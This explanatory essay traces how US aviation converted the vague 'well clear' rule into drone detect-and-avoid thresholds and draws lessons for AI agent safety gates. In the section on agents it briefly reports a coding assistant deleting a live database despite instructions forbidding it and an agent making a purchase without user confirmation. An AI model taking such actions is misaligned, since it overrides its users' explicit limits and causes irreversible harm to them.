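# Turning vague safety goals into numerical thresholds: from aviation's "well clear" rule to AI agents

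## What it takes to turn a safety goal into a number

Safety laws tend to state their goals in words, such as "take care", "keep a safe distance" or "do not sell a dangerous product". A threshold replaces the words with a measured value at which a decision changes, as a speed limit does for a traffic court. Choosing that value takes both engineering and negotiation. US aviation went through this process between 2009 and 2017, when drones forced regulators, researchers, companies and pilots to define a distance for a duty that had never had one. Since 2023, AI companies, legislators and standards bodies have been trying to set comparable thresholds for AI systems.

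### A rule with no distance in it

Section 91.113 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations specifies which of two aircraft must give way. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the other's right has priority. When they meet head-on, both pilots turn right. A balloon has priority over any other category of aircraft. These rules are precise, but the margin a pilot must leave is not. Under the current text, published as *Right-of-way rules* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". An overtaking pilot must turn right and pass "well clear" too. The section contains no figure in feet or seconds.

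The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has proposed a rule that would in some circumstances give drones flying beyond their operators' sight priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. A regulator can decide who yields to whom, even if the decision is contentious, but it cannot decree how much room is enough, because that depends on speeds, sensors and reaction times.

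The lack of a specified distance mattered little to a pilot in a cockpit. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) gives a test in words: the aircraft with the right of way should not have to manoeuvre to stay safe, and if somebody has to dodge an imminent collision, the other pilot did not yield properly. A pilot can apply this test by watching the other aircraft grow in the windscreen, allowing for its speed and the weather, and turning early, though two pilots might choose different distances and both be right.

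This is not to say that pilots are good at it. In the 1980s and 1990s J.W. Andrews, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, modelled the chance of spotting another aircraft as a rate per second of searching:

$$\lambda = \beta\,\frac{A}{r^2}\,\exp\left(\frac{-2.996\,r}{R}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the visible area of the other aircraft, $r$ its distance, $R$ the prevailing visibility, and $\beta$ a measure of how effectively pilots search, which Andrews fitted to flight tests. Doubling the distance cuts the rate to a quarter even in perfectly clear air. At the limit of visibility, haze cuts the rate by a further 95 percent. A small Cessna 172 shows about 110 square feet nose-on, against 430 from directly above or below, so it is hardest to see when it is coming straight at you. Underhill and colleagues, who updated the model, still think its results overstate how well human pilots spot other aircraft. The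 case for leaving the distance to judgment therefore rested on someone being there to exercise it, even though that judgment was imperfect.

In *UAS Well Clear Recovery against Non-Cooperative Intruders using Vertical Maneuvers*, the NASA engineers Cone, Thipphavong and colleagues point out that the regulations leave "well clear" to the pilot's interpretation, which is a difficulty for drones because they have no pilot on board. A drone instead carries a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors, alerts and guidance to replace a pilot looking out of the window. Software of this kind compares a measurement with a stored value, which someone has to set.

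The designers need the value even earlier, when they choose a radar. In the fastest head-on meetings that Cone and colleagues simulated, the aircraft approached each other at 370 knots, or about 625 feet per second. Each extra ten seconds of warning therefore adds roughly a nautical mile to the range at which the radar must detect the other aircraft. Whoever tests the finished system also needs a definition of failure to count the encounters it failed.

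### From goal to gate

A gate is a rule that forbids deployment until a system meets a threshold. Turning a phrase like "well clear" into a gate takes seven steps, and setting the threshold is only one of them.

| Link | For a drone avoiding traffic | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stay well clear of other aircraft | Nobody can tell whether the number is still the right one |
| Harmful event | A mid-air collision | People argue afterwards about what counted as harm |
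| Measurable quantity | Distance, height difference, time to closest approach | There is nothing to test |
| Test conditions | Speeds, angles, sensor errors, the other pilot's behaviour | A developer can pick easy encounters |
| Number | The value at which the drone has failed | Tests produce results but no pass or fail |
| Evidence | Simulations, flight tests, service records | The developer's word has to do |
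| Authority that can say no | The FAA | Failing the test changes nothing |

Choosing which quantity to set a threshold on is harder than it looks. Some aircraft carry no transponder (the device that reports an aircraft's height to others), so a drone must track them by radar alone, and radar measures climb and descent poorly. The committee writing the drone standard first proposed that, once a drone had come too close to such an aircraft, the system should stop suggesting climbs and descents if the radar's error in the other aircraft's vertical speed exceeded 200 feet per minute. Early tests at NASA showed that this error alone was an unreliable guide.

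Cone and colleagues then ran 108,000 simulated encounters, half with vertical manoeuvres allowed and half without, and found that the drone's own ability to climb and descend also mattered. The committee had based its cutoff on a reasonable quantity and nobody had cheated, but that quantity alone was not enough. The committee replaced the cutoff with an equation that uses the drone's climb or descent rate, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the current height difference.

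The same experiment shows why a result should be reported with its test conditions. The other aircraft never manoeuvred, and the simulated drone pilot took six seconds to act on each piece of guidance. Changing either assumption may change the separations, so saying that the system passed means little without describing the test.

The harmful event needs a definition too. Collisions are too rare to count in useful numbers, so researchers count near misses under a fixed definition. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and, at the same time, within 100 feet vertically. This definition makes near misses countable, but it excludes some encounters that may frighten the pilots, such as two aircraft passing 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. The well-clear boundary for drones is much further out (the committee eventually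 chose 450 feet of height, 4,000 feet of projected miss distance and 35 seconds) because a drone needs to react before a near mid-air collision occurs.

### Who writes the standard and who accepts it

The committee belongs to RTCA, a private non-profit association that began in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics. Aviation volunteers write RTCA's documents in deliberations open to the public, according to *RTCA*, a page by GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers. RTCA's *Path to Certification* says these volunteers come from industry, regulators and academia. It adds that RTCA certifies no products; the regulator judges compliance.

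A consensus standard gains legal weight in steps. First, an RTCA committee (Special Committee 228, for drones) agrees on a minimum operational performance standard, which specifies what the equipment must achieve but leaves the design to the manufacturer. Consensus requires general agreement, but not unanimity. FAA staff can take part and, with authorization, vote, but under the FAA's *Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2024), neither commits the agency to the result.

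Then the FAA decides whether to use the standard. Federal policy, based on a 1995 statute, requires the agency to prefer consensus standards to its own unless they conflict with the law or are "impractical". The FAA defines "impractical" to include standards that are inadequate or merely less useful than another, so it has plenty of room to refuse. If it accepts the standard, the agency can cite it in a technical standard order, which sets minimum performance for one type of equipment. A manufacturer that meets the order is authorized to build the equipment, but installing it in an aircraft requires further approval, according to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*.

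The relevant order for drones is TSO-C211a, which took effect on 26 February 2026 and incorporates the RTCA standard DO-365C, as Unmanned Airspace reported in *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. By then RTCA had a newer edition, DO-365D. According to RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2024), the FAA had no plan to revise the order for that edition, though a company could propose using it in its own certification project. The FAA may also change a standard when approving it, as it did in May 2025 with one for small aeroplanes from ASTM, another standards body (FAA, 2025).

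The duty stays in the law, and the standard is a means of compliance, an accepted way for applicants to show they have met the duty. They may propose another way. Engineers can therefore revise the numbers without changing the regulation, and the final decision rests with an agency that was not required to accept the standard.

### One in a billion

The well-clear boundary is a distance, but a target level of safety is the highest rate of a stated harm that a regulator will accept, usually measured per flight hour. Aviation's most familiar example is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. People often mistake this for the FAA's target crash rate.

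The figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition in the systems of a large transport aeroplane. A failure condition is a particular way for things to go wrong, such as losing all control of pitch. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a "catastrophic" condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, on the order of $10^{-7}$ per hour for "hazardous" ones and $10^{-5}$ for "major" ones.

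The billion came out of some rough arithmetic for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

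$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Whether the limit applies per condition or per aeroplane makes a large difference. In a fleet that flies 60 million hours over its life, one condition exactly at the limit would be expected to cause 0.06 catastrophes, so probably none, while a hundred such conditions would be expected to cause six.

Meeting the number is not enough to pass. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a calculation of $10^{-9}$ does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals, and it does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew error. The rate is also hard to verify, because a single aeroplane would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate it from the failure rates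 of components, which the FAA acknowledges are seldom precise. The figure has stayed in use since the 1970s because the number, the design rules around it and a lot of engineering judgment have together produced a good service record.

### Why agents, and why a gate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps and acts through tools or accounts with little supervision. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to read. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that modify code and manage databases. It cites failures in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

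AI agents raise a problem fairly similar to that of drones, which have no pilot on board. Earlier software was tolerable largely because a person checked its output before anything happened, and an agent acts without that check. Some of an agent's actions are also irreversible, which is the main argument for a requirement before deployment rather than a penalty after it. The thresholds that AI companies have published since 2023 mostly concern capability, or what a model is able to do, rather than how often an agent does something harmful while carrying out an ordinary task.

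An average success rate does not show how serious an agent's failures are. Two agents can each fail one task in a hundred, one by garbling a date format and the other by deleting files. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. They cite aviation as a model, but they describe its target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, omitting that it applies to each failure condition separately. Applying the figure to agents in that form would hold them to a standard that aviation does not apply to aeroplanes.

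### How a number goes wrong

Gaming means meeting the measure without achieving the goal it stands for. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A test score and the underlying safety tend to move together until approval depends on the test. Developers then have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may not be to improve safety. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that tunes its system against a known test can believe it is improving the system.

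Underspecification means leaving open what to measure, under which conditions, or what follows from the result. Even a numerical limit such as "no more than one harmful action in ten thousand" is underspecified until someone has decided what counts as one action, who judges the harm, which tasks go into the test and whether a failing agent stays off the market.

Industry capture occurs when regulated companies shape a rule or its enforcement to suit themselves at the public's expense. Industry involvement alone is not capture, and a committee without manufacturers would write worse numbers, because manufacturers know what their radars can do. But they also know which numbers they could meet cheaply. As a formal guard against capture, US standards policy requires balance, meaning that a range of parties must have meaningful involvement, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making".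 The FAA order also has a section on avoiding dominance, but that section restrains the government's own representatives on the committee.

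## 2009–2011: "well clear" becomes a level of collision risk

In October 2009 an FAA-sponsored workshop on drones defined "well clear" without a number. Two aircraft are well clear as long as they can keep a safe distance "so as not to cause the initiation of a collision avoidance maneuver". *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011), a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, cites this definition and proposes a replacement. The workshop had divided the job of avoiding other aircraft, normally done by a pilot on board, into two functions. Self-separation keeps the drone well clear, usually through gentle turns that follow the right-of-way rules. Collision avoidance is a harder manoeuvre, used as a last resort when a collision is imminent, and a drone was no longer well clear once it needed one.

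Weibel and colleagues objected that this makes the boundary depend on which avoidance system is fitted. An engineer must know when the system will act to find the boundary, and that timing differs between systems, as do the responses of the pilots who carry out their instructions. New software could move the boundary even if the traffic stayed the same. Suppose two drones fly the same path past the same Cessna, one with a system that acts 20 seconds before a collision and the other with a system that acts 30 seconds before. At 25 seconds, the first drone is still well clear and the second is not, though the people in the Cessna are in the same danger. A manufacturer could even shrink the boundary by making its system act later.

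### From a distance to a probability

Their alternative was to treat "well clear" as a separation standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, defines a separation standard as the minimum displacement between an aircraft and a hazard that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. Under this definition, the acceptable risk determines the minimum distance or time.

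The agency's guidance allows two ways to justify such a standard: matching the performance of a system that regulators already accept, or calculating the risk and comparing it with a target level of safety. Weibel and colleagues reasoned from pilots' behaviour rather than working towards a specific target. Pilots of ordinary aircraft turn away once continuing seems too risky, and the researchers looked for the relative position at which that would happen. They gave no measurement of how much risk pilots tolerate, so their method could convert a risk level into a distance but could not determine which risk level to use.

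The quantity they calculated is a conditional probability. Let $s$ be a position of the other aircraft relative to one's own, such as 4,000 feet ahead at the same height. Then

$$P(\text{NMAC}\mid s)=\frac{\text{encounters that pass through } s \text{ and end in a near mid-air collision}}{\text{all encounters that pass through } s}$$

where NMAC stands for near mid-air collision. If two simulated aircraft pass through $s$ and one of them goes on to a near mid-air collision, the probability is 50 percent. The risk is unmitigated, meaning that it is the chance of harm if nobody takes avoiding action. Counting near misses in place of collisions also requires an assumption, namely that a near miss is equally likely to become a collision whatever the angle or speed.

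A figure of 5 percent on this scale is the risk of a near mid-air collision once another aircraft has reached the boundary, so it measures something different from aviation's one in a billion. Suppose an aircraft reaches a drone's boundary once in 1,000 flight hours. If no one reacted, there would be one near mid-air collision per 20,000 hours. A detect-and-avoid system that resolved nine in ten of those would reduce that to one per 200,000 hours. Judging overall safety therefore also requires knowing how often aircraft reach the boundary and how well the drone responds.

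### Building encounters out of radar records

Near misses are too rare to estimate such probabilities from recorded cases, so Weibel and colleagues used an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic meetings between aircraft. Their laboratory had built the model from US radar data, as Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*.

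That project collected roughly a year of data from 130 radars, and Weibel and colleagues describe their model as the product of one year of data. But the part they used, which covers aircraft flying under visual flight rules without help from air traffic control, came from only two weeks, 1–7 December 2007 and 1–7 June 2008, with a total of 74,000 flight hours. Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues (2008) compared seasons and regions in *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 1.0* and judged the two weeks representative.

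The researchers picked out these aircraft by their transponder code, 1200, which pilots flying visually use when no controller has assigned them another. From each radar track they extracted the speed, climb rate and turn rate, sorted the values into bins, and counted how often an aircraft went from one bin to another. For the climb rate $\dot h$, the chance of moving from bin $a$ to bin $b$ in the next time step, in airspace class $C$ and altitude layer $L$, is simply a share of the observed moves:

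$$P(\dot h_{t+1}=b \mid \dot h_t=a,\,C,\,L)=\frac{N(a\to b;\,C,L)}{\sum_{k}N(a\to k;\,C,L)}$$

Drawing from these tables step by step produces a new flight path with the same statistics as the recorded ones.

It is difficult to decide which variables should depend on which. A model that omits a real link, such as the one between turning and climbing, will generate flights that rarely happen, but there is too little data to estimate the probabilities if every variable is linked to every other. Kochenderfer and colleagues scored candidate networks by how probable each made the radar data, and the highest-scoring network had 9,296 parameters. Earlier encounter models had allowed an aircraft at most one change of motion in each dimension, so a descending aircraft could not level off and then climb. The radar tracks showed that aircraft often changed their motion several times in the last minute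 before closest approach.

Weibel and colleagues generated ten million pairs of flight paths. They put one aircraft at 7,500 feet, in the centre of a cylinder with a radius of three nautical miles and a height of 2,000 feet, and started the other on the cylinder's surface. Both turned, climbed and descended as the radar-tracked aircraft had, but neither reacted to the other. The simulator included Andrews's model of how well pilots spot traffic, but the team left it out of the calculation.

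### An acorn 8,000 feet long

The results form a map of the area around the aircraft, with contours of equal risk. Another aircraft 4,000 feet straight ahead at the same height has a 10 percent chance of a near mid-air collision. The 5 percent contour reaches about 8,000 feet ahead, 3,000 feet to each side and 3,000 feet behind, in a shape that the paper compares to an acorn. It extends farthest ahead because most of the dangerous traffic comes from that direction. Overtaking aircraft are less common and approach more slowly.

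The 5 percent contour extends only about 200 feet above the aircraft. Its slope is shallow, so a flat ceiling and floor would approximate it well. Weibel and colleagues suggested 300 feet to leave some margin.

They also mapped the time to closest approach, or tau. Straight ahead of the aircraft, the 5 percent contour coincides with an average tau of about 45 seconds. The match is worse to the sides, where many approaching aircraft turn away before they become a threat. Averaged over all positions, a tau of 45 seconds again corresponds to about 5 percent.

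Experts at the FAA workshops had recommended a time limit, which has the advantage over a distance limit of accounting for closing speed. Two aircraft closing at about 105 knots cover 8,000 feet in 45 seconds, but at 370 knots, the closing speed in Cone and colleagues' fastest head-on encounters, they cover it in only 13 seconds. A time limit works less well in slow encounters, where two aircraft can drift very close while the estimated time stays long. The standards committee later adopted a modified tau to correct for this.

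### Why 5 percent?

Weibel and colleagues used 5 percent because it was the lowest level they could feasibly compute, though nobody had shown that it was safe enough. They had too little data to draw a 1 percent contour in the horizontal plane. They drew one in the vertical plane, but it was noisy behind the aircraft, which they attributed to limited computing time.

Some statistics show why lower risks demand so much more simulation. If $n$ independent encounters pass through a small region and the true risk there is $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is

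$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a region's risk with a relative standard error of a tenth takes about 1,900 encounters if the risk is 5 percent and about 9,900 if it is 1 percent. Each region on the map needs its own encounters, so even ten million in total can leave some regions with too few.

This matters because the distance is sensitive to the risk level. Lowering the risk level from 10 percent to 5 percent doubled how far the boundary extended straight ahead, from 4,000 feet to 8,000. A stricter level might also have changed the boundary's shape. In the vertical plane, the 1 percent contour bulges up and down ahead of the aircraft, apparently because climbing and descending traffic enters the conflict there. A flat limit of 300 feet would fit that contour poorly.

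Weibel and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and wrote that choosing the risk level would need further work as part of an overall safety calculation. Still, their 2011 paper introduced a specific figure into the discussion, chosen partly because of the computing time required. The committee later tuned its boundary to 1.5 percent, and simulations since then have raised doubts about such estimates.

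### The airliner's alarm

The boundary had to account for collision-avoidance systems on other aircraft as well as collision risk. Larger airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks close, issues a "resolution advisory" telling the pilot to climb or descend. A drone that stayed outside its own boundary should not keep setting off these advisories.

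| | Boundary suggested in 2011 | TCAS advisory settings at 7,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | About 45 seconds on average | 25 seconds |
| Height difference | 300 feet | 600 feet |
| Horizontal distance | 8,000 feet ahead, 3,000 feet to the sides and behind | 3,340 feet, as a backstop when aircraft close slowly |

The two can conflict even though 45 seconds comes well before 25, because 45 seconds is an average and some of the aircraft at any given position are closing much faster than the rest. To see how often this matters, Weibel and colleagues fitted one simulated aircraft with TCAS and recorded the advisories without letting the aircraft obey them, so that the flight paths and the collision risk stayed the same. They found that preventing advisories would require a far larger boundary than one based on collision risk alone.

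The conflict is clearer with vertical distances. TCAS alerts when it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 600 feet vertically, so a drone flying 400 feet below an airliner could trigger an advisory even though it is outside the suggested boundary.

Aircraft flying visually and aircraft flying on instruments often pass 500 feet apart by design, so with a 600-foot boundary, a drone would have to count a pass that crewed aircraft make routinely as a failure. TCAS already produces unwanted alerts in these encounters. In a chart of advisories, the FAA (2012) attributed 65 percent to this 500-foot spacing. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some aviation organisations wanted fewer of the advisories that pilots see as unnecessary. Later FAA slides point out that an advisory does not necessarily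 mean that a near mid-air collision has occurred or that anyone has broken a separation standard.

A collision probability cannot settle this question, because part of it is how many needless alarms airline pilots should put up with so that drones can fly closer. Weibel and colleagues left it open, noting that much of the traffic flying visually may not carry TCAS. They had rejected the workshop's definition because it tied "well clear" to an avoidance system, but TCAS, the most widespread such system, ended up constraining their own boundary. A later NASA paper, *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, went further and based its boundaries on the TCAS advisory logic.

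### What the simulation left out

The simulated aircraft were flying visually, with no controller involved. Pilots on instrument flight plans must also see and avoid others when the weather allows, but controllers usually keep them apart. A controller's instruction to one aircraft changes the geometry of the encounter. Weibel and colleagues said nobody had determined whether controllers' separation standards amount to "well clear". Their laboratory had a second model for encounters in which controllers intervene, and Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that a complete evaluation of drones would need both models.

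The simulated drone flew like existing crewed aircraft because the simulation drew its flight path from the same radar statistics. Real drones may cruise more slowly or climb faster. More traffic would probably approach a slow drone from behind, where the acorn is short.

Leaving out avoidance probably overstates the risk, since pilots who see each other usually steer apart, though a badly judged turn can create a new conflict. The omission is defensible here because the boundary is supposed to mark when a pilot would start to act, and it makes sense to assume that nobody has acted before then. But the same numbers would be a poor forecast of how many near misses drones will have.

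Wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft, is also missing, though it can endanger a small aircraft that passes too far away to collide. The radar sample represents balloons, gliders and ultralights poorly because they do not fly like the aircraft that transmit code 1200. They are among the aircraft a drone may have to detect without the help of a transponder.

The choice of altitude may matter as much as any of these. Weibel and colleagues ran everything at 7,500 feet, which they called representative, but in a million encounters that Kochenderfer and colleagues generated from the same model, most aircraft were below 5,000 feet. Small drones fly even lower, at heights many of the older encounter models were never meant to cover, according to *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (Weinert, Brittain and colleagues, 2021). By then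 the laboratory had built new models for heights from 50 to 5,000 feet above the ground. These did not cover aircraft taking off, landing or circling near an airport, so the team was gathering another set of flight records, which RTCA's drone committee needed to write requirements for drones using airports.

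## 2013–2017: a committee agrees on the numbers

In January 2013 a second FAA-sponsored workshop published a new definition of "well clear" as a safe distance that would not normally lead either aircraft to start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. The definition still did not include a number. The NASA study *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria for Encounters* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) set out two principles for choosing one. The distance should be large enough that a passing drone does not trigger an airliner's TCAS, prompt a controller to issue a traffic alert or worry a nearby pilot. It should also be small enough that drones do not disrupt the flow of traffic by turning away from other aircraft too often. Any number would be a compromise between these principles, and the people who had to agree on it did not all have the same priority.

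### Who was on the committee

RTCA formed a committee in 2004 to write overarching standards for drones but later disbanded it for lack of progress, according to UAS Vision's *First Interim Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid Released*. Special Committee 228, which began work in 2013, had a much smaller job. NASA's *UAS-NAS Stakeholder Feedback Report* (2016) describes it as two technical barriers (avoiding traffic, and keeping the radio link between drone and pilot) and one limited kind of operation, a large drone flying to and from the airspace above 18,000 feet. Small drones were out of scope. The narrower job is probably a good part of why this committee finished.

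The committee had nearly 500 members from government and industry. The FAA (2013) announced before one of the committee's first meetings that members of the public could speak at meetings if the chairman agreed. George Ligler, an aviation consultant, was a co-chair. Jim Williams, who ran the FAA's drone integration office, was the agency's lead representative. The FAA wanted a standard it could apply without rewriting the rules for everybody else.

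NASA took a leading role in the working group on detect-and-avoid systems. Its researchers joined weekly teleconferences, showed the other members their plans before each test, and reported the results. Their early simulations used retired air traffic controllers. After an FAA manager recommended active controllers, the agency supplied members of the controllers' union for later tests.

The manufacturers' interest was commercial. AIN's *Preliminary Standards Released for Large Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) reports that NASA's test drone, the five-ton Ikhana, carried a General Atomics radar, a BAE Systems position-broadcasting transponder and a Honeywell TCAS computer. A Honeywell vice president told AIN that the company and its customers were excited about the products they were aiming at.

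NASA's role bears on whether industry captured the committee, because the committee did not have to take its risk figures from the companies that would sell the equipment. NASA was not neutral either, since its project's stated goal was to reduce the technical barriers to flying drones in ordinary airspace. Industry still holds a large share of the committee's official positions. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) list a co-chair from the company Reliable Robotics, a vacant second co-chair seat, a secretary from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace and a representative from the FAA.

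### Three candidates on one scale

The numbers came from a smaller group, the Science and Research Panel (SARP), which worked for a committee of federal agencies interested in drones. The panel coordinated parallel research by NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017).

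The panel compared three candidates. One set the boundary at 30 seconds, 6,000 feet horizontally and 475 feet vertically, with an extra rule for aircraft about to reach the same height. Park, Lee and Mueller used this version in *Investigating Detect-and-Avoid Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* when they presented NASA's work on sensors to the committee in August 2014. Another used 35 seconds, 4,000 feet horizontally and 700 feet vertically. The Air Force's candidate had a different form. The NASA slides *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions* refer to its "horizontal cone" and note that TCAS often went off beyond the end of that cone in head-on and crossing encounters.

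The candidates were hard to compare directly because their shapes differed so much, and one could look safer just by being bigger. The panel therefore tuned the 30-second and 35-second candidates to the same unmitigated risk, a 1.5 percent chance of a near mid-air collision once an aircraft had crossed the boundary. The calculation used Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, which was also used for the 2011 risk contours. Johnson and colleagues do not explain why the panel chose 1.5 percent.

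With the risk held equal, the panel could compare the candidates on other grounds, and NASA's slides use two. The first is how often an airliner's TCAS would issue an advisory while the drone still counted as well clear, which is plainly undesirable. The second is how many times per flight hour drones would cross the boundary. The presenter was less sure how to judge this rate. One slide reads, "Intuition tells me the lower the rate the better", but a boundary that drones cross often is presumably large, so it may be safer but also larger than controllers will accept.

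### How modified tau works

Both tuned candidates used modified tau, which the designers of TCAS had introduced because plain tau (distance divided by closing speed) is unreliable in slow encounters. Modified tau adds a distance $D$ inside which the remaining time counts as zero:

$$\tau_{\text{mod}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{r^2-D^2}{r\,v} & \text{if } r>D\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } r\le D\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and $v$ is the rate at which $r$ is shrinking. If the aircraft are farther apart than $D$ and not getting closer, modified tau is infinite. TCAS uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft, including their difference in height, but the 2013 workshop decided that drones should use only the horizontal distance.

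In the final definition, a drone loses well clear when all three of these are true at the same moment:

- modified tau is 35 seconds or less, with $D$ = 4,000 feet;
- the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both kept their present course and speed;
- their current height difference is 450 feet or less.

Take a drone and a light aeroplane meeting head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 300 knots, or about 506 feet per second. They are on course to collide, so the second and third conditions already hold and only the time matters. At a distance of 20,000 feet,

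$$\tau_{\text{mod}}=\frac{20{,}000^2-4{,}000^2}{20{,}000\times 506.3}\approx 37.9\text{ seconds},$$

and the drone is still well clear. Four seconds later the aircraft are 18,000 feet apart, modified tau is 33.8 seconds, and the drone has lost well clear. The changeover comes at about 18,600 feet, or three nautical miles. At a closing speed of 100 knots it would come at about 7,900 feet.

If the aeroplane instead approaches from behind at the same height, closing at only 10 knots, plain tau at 3,900 feet is 231 seconds. A 35-second limit on plain tau would not be breached until the aeroplane was about 590 feet away. Modified tau at 3,900 feet is zero, so the drone has already lost well clear. The extra distance is useful even when the aeroplane is nearly four minutes behind, because closing speeds can change quickly. If a turn raised the closing speed to 150 knots, the aircraft would have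 about 15 seconds left from 3,900 feet and little more than two from 590 feet.

The second condition prevents the opposite error. Suppose the two aircraft in the head-on case fly parallel tracks 6,000 feet apart. When the distance between them is 17,000 feet, modified tau is about 34 seconds, which is under the limit. But they will pass 6,000 feet apart, 2,000 feet more than the horizontal condition requires, so this does not count as a loss of well clear.

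The vertical condition doesn't take time into account, so an aircraft 500 feet directly above a drone is outside the boundary no matter how fast it is descending.

### Agreement at 700 feet, and the pilots' objection

At a meeting in Washington, probably the one in August 2014, the committee announced that it had agreed on 35 seconds, 4,000 feet and 700 feet. *Inside GNSS*'s "RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules" reports that the committee chose this version because it best limited the number of TCAS advisories. The working group still had concerns about how the new boundary would work in practice and planned to discuss them further.

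At the same meeting, the Air Line Pilots Association, a long-standing member of the committee, raised a different objection. The boundary concerned self-separation, or how a drone keeps out of trouble, and the union wanted to know what would happen when that failed. "It seems like we're just focusing on self separation," said Bridger Newman, one of its safety specialists, who added that the union would not agree to that. Sean Cassidy, the union's first vice president, told Inside GNSS that airliners owed their record on midair collisions to TCAS, and that the other aircraft in the same airspace needed similar technology to maintain it.

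Williams replied that existing rules specified which aircraft must carry TCAS and that a drone meeting those criteria would have to carry it too. The FAA did not plan to extend the requirement to all drones. He also called the wording of the committee's white paper "unfortunate". Ligler thought that good people were reading the paper in different ways, and he took on the job of sorting out the confusion.

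Part of the dispute was over which committee should do this work. Another RTCA committee, SC-147, writes the standards for TCAS. One expert, who did not want to be named, warned that if SC-228 worked alone, it could produce a conflicting standard that the FAA would never adopt. The two committees were already talking. SC-147's agenda for June 2014, published in the Federal Register (2014), included approval of an agreement between them.

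The union's objection was sound. A well-clear boundary defines when a drone has failed at its first task, staying well clear of other aircraft. It doesn't cover the second task, avoiding a collision after the first has failed, so a manufacturer could meet it in testing with a drone that has no last-resort manoeuvre.

### From 700 feet to 450

By the time Johnson and colleagues published their study in 2015, the vertical figure had fallen to 450 feet. Thipphavong and colleagues write that the panel recommended a definition, RTCA's committee and the FAA gave feedback, and the parties reached a consensus that took that feedback into account. Thipphavong and colleagues do not say who asked for the lower figure.

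The reason is that a 700-foot limit would count routine 500-foot passes between aircraft flying visually and aircraft flying on instruments as losses of well clear. Johnson and colleagues cite the paragraph of the FAA's controller handbook that allows such passes.

But any limit below 500 feet is inside the 600-foot threshold that TCAS uses at most of the altitudes involved, so no single number could suit both TCAS and the controllers. The panel originally favoured TCAS but sided with the controllers in its final recommendation.

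To measure the drawbacks of this, Johnson and colleagues simulated about 18,000 drone flights a day against recorded traffic, using a NASA program that models the whole US airspace. The traffic came from military radar records of aircraft flying visually on 24 days in January, April, July and October 2012, averaging 23,000 flights a day. The drones flew nine kinds of mission, including cargo transport, air taxi flights, fire monitoring and flood mapping. None of the simulated aircraft took avoiding action.

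| | 30-second candidate | 35 seconds, 700 feet | 35 seconds, 450 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal limit | 6,000 feet | 4,000 feet | 4,000 feet |
| Vertical limit | 475 feet, or same height within 20 seconds | 700 feet | 450 feet |
| Losses of well clear | 18,139 | 16,867 | 11,938 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Losses that led to a near mid-air collision | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
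| Losses with a TCAS advisory beforehand | 4.8% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

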